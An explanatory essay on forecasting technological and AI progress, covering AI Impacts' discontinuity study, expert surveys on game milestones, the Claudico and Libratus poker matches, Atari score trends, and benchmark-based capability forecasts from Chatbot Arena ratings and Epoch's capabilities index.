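Extending a trend works only if the trend doesn't break. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept expanding until 2020, researchers looked for breaks in 38 trends from 21 areas, including ship size, explosives and chess ratings. They measured a jump by how many years early it arrived:

jump in years = (new value − last value) / (earlier gain per year) − years since the last value.

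In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new development then took it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years and then judged which ones clearly departed from a well-established trend.

| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
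|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Clear departures from the trend | 20 | 14 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused its 14 clear jumps of more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate. One was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which in 1858 carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took more than a week. Another was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable but expects the broad picture to hold.

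These counts overstate how often an ordinary trend jumps, because the researchers picked trends they suspected of jumping. They offer the figures as a loose upper bound. That bound also depends on whether we count jumps per year or per data point. The average trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, which is about a 1% chance per decade. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, so a rating list that gains one new record a year would have a 13% chance of at least one jump in ten years. The yearly figure is so low partly because some of the trends go back thousands of years with very few data points.

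The size of a jump depends on which curve the researcher extends. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. Naval ship sizes also fit a curve that accelerates towards infinity in the 1860s, and by that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. The dispute over AlphaGo was also about which curve to extend.

A jump equal to ten years of earlier progress is a high threshold for games. The Swedish chess list had no jump that large between 1984 and 2018, and AlphaGo's jump of four to seven years would also fall short. Yet jumps far below this threshold can still make a forecast badly wrong, because ten years of chess progress at 40 points a year is 400 points, enough to raise a program's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 91%.

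Game ratings may also be less prone to large jumps than most of what the group studied. Of the 88 jumps, 73 occurred in 16 measures of a product's features, such as the height of a building, which may not be what its builders care about most. Six measures of how well a product did its main job had two jumps in total, neither larger than 100 years of progress. A rating is more like these six, since the purpose of a game program is to win, but six is a small sample.

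Observers could have foreseen some jumps by watching a second trend. Aeroplane speeds were rising much faster than ship speeds, but aeroplanes lacked the range to cross the Atlantic until 1919, when the record for the fastest crossing jumped. Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the similar jump that rockets produced in 1957. Language models that play chess face a threshold of this kind because they must make legal moves, so the share of legal moves should have its own trend line.

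### What researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016 about when 32 milestones would become feasible. Each milestone was put to a random group of at least 24 researchers. Seven of the milestones involved playing games. Levermore (2023) checked which had happened by February 2023.

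| Milestone | Median wait, Grace and colleagues | Median wait, Levermore | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 years | 4 years | no |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 3 | yes |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 6 | 5 | no |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 6.6 | 5 | no |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 | 10 | no |
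| Match a novice at a randomly chosen computer game | 12.4 | 10 | no |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 17.6 | 8.5 | no |

Both columns of waits come from the same survey. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, and others gave the chance of reaching it within a fixed number of years. Grace and colleagues combined the two kinds of answer into one distribution, while Levermore used only the first kind. Using only the first kind moves the forecast for Go from 2034 to around the end of 2024.

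The Go milestone is hard because it limits how many games the AI can train on. The survey estimated that Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 games in his life. AlphaGo Zero played about a hundred times as many in its first three days of training.

StarCraft came closest of the unmet milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a follow-up survey, explains that AlphaStar beat top players but not the very best. The Atari verdict is debatable, since DeepMind's program Agent57 had beaten the usual human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard test set in 2020. The organisers of the 2023 survey evidently regarded these questions as open, since *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) still lists StarCraft, Angry Birds and Atari as milestones. The StarCraft milestone requires a program to win at least half its games while seeing only a video of the screen.

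Levermore graded all 32 forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore considers this fairly good and points out that they would have done worse if all their dates had been 50% further away.

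That praise is a little generous. Levermore estimates that the researchers expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then, and ten happened. Someone who gave every milestone a 28% chance would have scored 0.22. The researchers had the overall pace about right, but their judgments about which milestones would come first barely improved their score. Levermore rounded their probabilities down, which may have hidden some of their skill.

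The surveyed experts were too optimistic about games. With Levermore's rounding, their probabilities for the seven milestones in the table add up to 2.7 expected successes, but only one occurred. The most likely reason is that laboratories lost interest. The survey defined "feasible" as something a leading laboratory *could* do within a year if it chose to, but Levermore could count only what somebody had publicly done. A program that wins at Angry Birds, for example, has little commercial value. In the 1989 chess survey, the experts' median forecast was three years too late, so there is no standard correction for expert forecasts.

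### Poker, a milestone without a trend

Researchers correctly forecast only one game milestone, and there was almost no data on it. The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which two players may bet anything up to all their chips. Programs had played one another for years, but the evidence of how they compared with leading professionals comes mainly from two matches, in each of which a Carnegie Mellon University program faced four specialists.

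Claudico lost the first match, in spring 2015, by 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands. Libratus won the second, in January 2017, by 1,766,250 chips over 120,000 hands. Computer poker researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, and was 100 chips in these matches.

| Program | Hands | Win rate per hand | Approximate standard error |
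|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | −92 | 48 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | +147 | 40 |

The errors are large because luck in the cards strongly affects the results, even though the organisers dealt each set of cards twice with the sides reversed. The standard error of 40 follows from Libratus's result being significant at the 99.98% level. If hands were equally noisy in 2015, Claudico's loss was 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual 95% threshold. It was still possible that the two sides were equally strong after 80,000 hands, a far larger sample than a chess match of six or ten games.

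In 2015 a forecaster had only one poker match to go on, which was not enough to estimate a trend. A straight line drawn afterwards through the 2015 and 2017 results puts the AI level with the professionals around the start of 2016, give or take a few months. But not all the opponents were the same, and two results can't show whether progress between them was steady. Researchers surveyed in mid-2016, when humans had won the only such match, still expected AI to succeed by early 2020. Their milestone involved tables with many players, which Libratus could not handle. Its successor Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019.

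### Atari scores

The Atari test set does have a series of numbers to extrapolate. Researchers report a program's score in each of several dozen games as a percentage of a professional tester's score, then take the median or mean across the games. In early 2016 Miles Brundage drew linear and exponential trend lines through the best results. In May he predicted a median of 190 to 250% by the end of the year.

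Two DeepMind papers that autumn reported scores roughly at the bottom and top of Brundage's range. Only the higher score counted, because he was forecasting the best one, and he judged the forecast "about right". He acknowledged that he had chosen the range by eye and might be biased in his own favour. The forecast also covered only about eight months, and its range of 190 to 250% was quite wide.

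A median above 100% means only that a program beats the tester in at least half the games. The mean is an even worse guide to whether a program beats testers at every game, because a few very high scores can dominate it. Brundage predicted that at the end of 2017 the median would be 300 to 500% (80% confidence) and the mean 1,500 to 4,000% (60% confidence).

Brundage also made forecasts in 2017 without a trend line, including a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. AlphaStar did so that December. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he gave himself a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than chance. He did best in fields he knew well and where he could extrapolate numbers, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or on a sense that a subject was fashionable. Even the numerical forecasts needed some interpretation, because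 he had forgotten to specify some of the criteria for judging them.

### From Chatbot Arena ratings to test scores

General language models have ratings even though they have no single opponent to beat. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used these ratings to predict how well models would do as agents, which work through a task step by step with software tools.

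Their method has two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the ratings of the models that were the best at their release:

rating = c × release date + d.

They then used all the models to fit an S-shaped curve from ratings to scores on a given test:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × rating + b))).

The constants a, b, c and d are estimated from the data. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, so a test is like an opponent with a fixed rating, and the model's expected score against it rises from near 0 to near 1.

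To check the method, Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models with scores on six older tests and divided them into four groups by release date. They fitted the equations to the earliest group and predicted the next group's scores, then fitted them to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. For the leading models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from dates. Using a summary of each model's scores on other tests instead of its Arena rating reduced the error slightly, to 8.2 points, but the team chose Arena ratings because they were available for almost every leading model. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, much shorter than the periods the team later forecast.

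| Test | Simple set-up, January 2026 | Best set-up, January 2026 | Date of reaching the target | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.73 | – | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

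The target on the first two tests is 90% with the best set-up. On RE-Bench it is a score of 1, the level of human experts. All three ranges extend further on the late side, as happens when a forecaster divides a rating gap by an uncertain slope.

The two set-ups differ so much because the software around a model affects its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. At the start of 2026, the best published score was about 81%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The 87% forecast was therefore about six points too high, which is within the method's usual error. The 54% forecast was a cautious figure for models with little help from surrounding software.

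The date for reaching 90% is harder to judge because a higher score may no longer mean that models have become more skilled. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI declared the test no longer useful in February 2026, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

### A common scale for tests and models

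Most tests become too easy within a few years, which cuts short any trend based on one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Epoch AI uses a rescaled version for its Epoch Capabilities Index. In their model,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is a model's capability, D is a test's difficulty and α controls how quickly scores on that test rise. If α were ln(10)/400 for every test, this would be the Elo formula. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through a chain of others, just as common opponents connect two chess clubs. Only differences count here too, so the researchers set the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, at zero, and fixed its α at 1 to define the unit.

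The researchers held back a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This shows that the method can fill gaps in a table of existing results, which is easier than predicting how future models will perform. To test forecasting, they extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, a cut-off they chose because it was the hardest one for the method. The forecast was slightly too low over the following year because reasoning models arrived just after the cut-off.

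Over the whole period from 2023, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. The published forecast is for October 2028, but later scores allow an early check. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are 0.88 units apart on the original scale and 20.75 points apart on the index, so 0.55 units is about 13 index points. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At that rate, the top score would be 159 in late April 2026 and 161 in early June. Epoch AI rated GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 in April, and no model on its list had passed that by early June, when Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0.

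The forecast did well, though ten months is a short test and the index's 95% range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158 to 170. Ho and colleagues had also found signs that progress sped up in April 2024, to 0.69 units a year. At that pace, the forecast would be 161.5 for April and 163.6 for June. The April result is closer to this faster forecast, while the June result is closer to the slower one. Their method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

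A single capability score also leaves out each model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test of identifying where photographs were taken.

No people are on this scale, so the trend cannot give a date for passing them. Ho and colleagues linked the scale to human performance indirectly, through time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model can complete at a set success rate. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with both figures and checked it on the rest, where capability explained 85% of the variation. Extending the trend to October 2028 then gives a time horizon of about 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.
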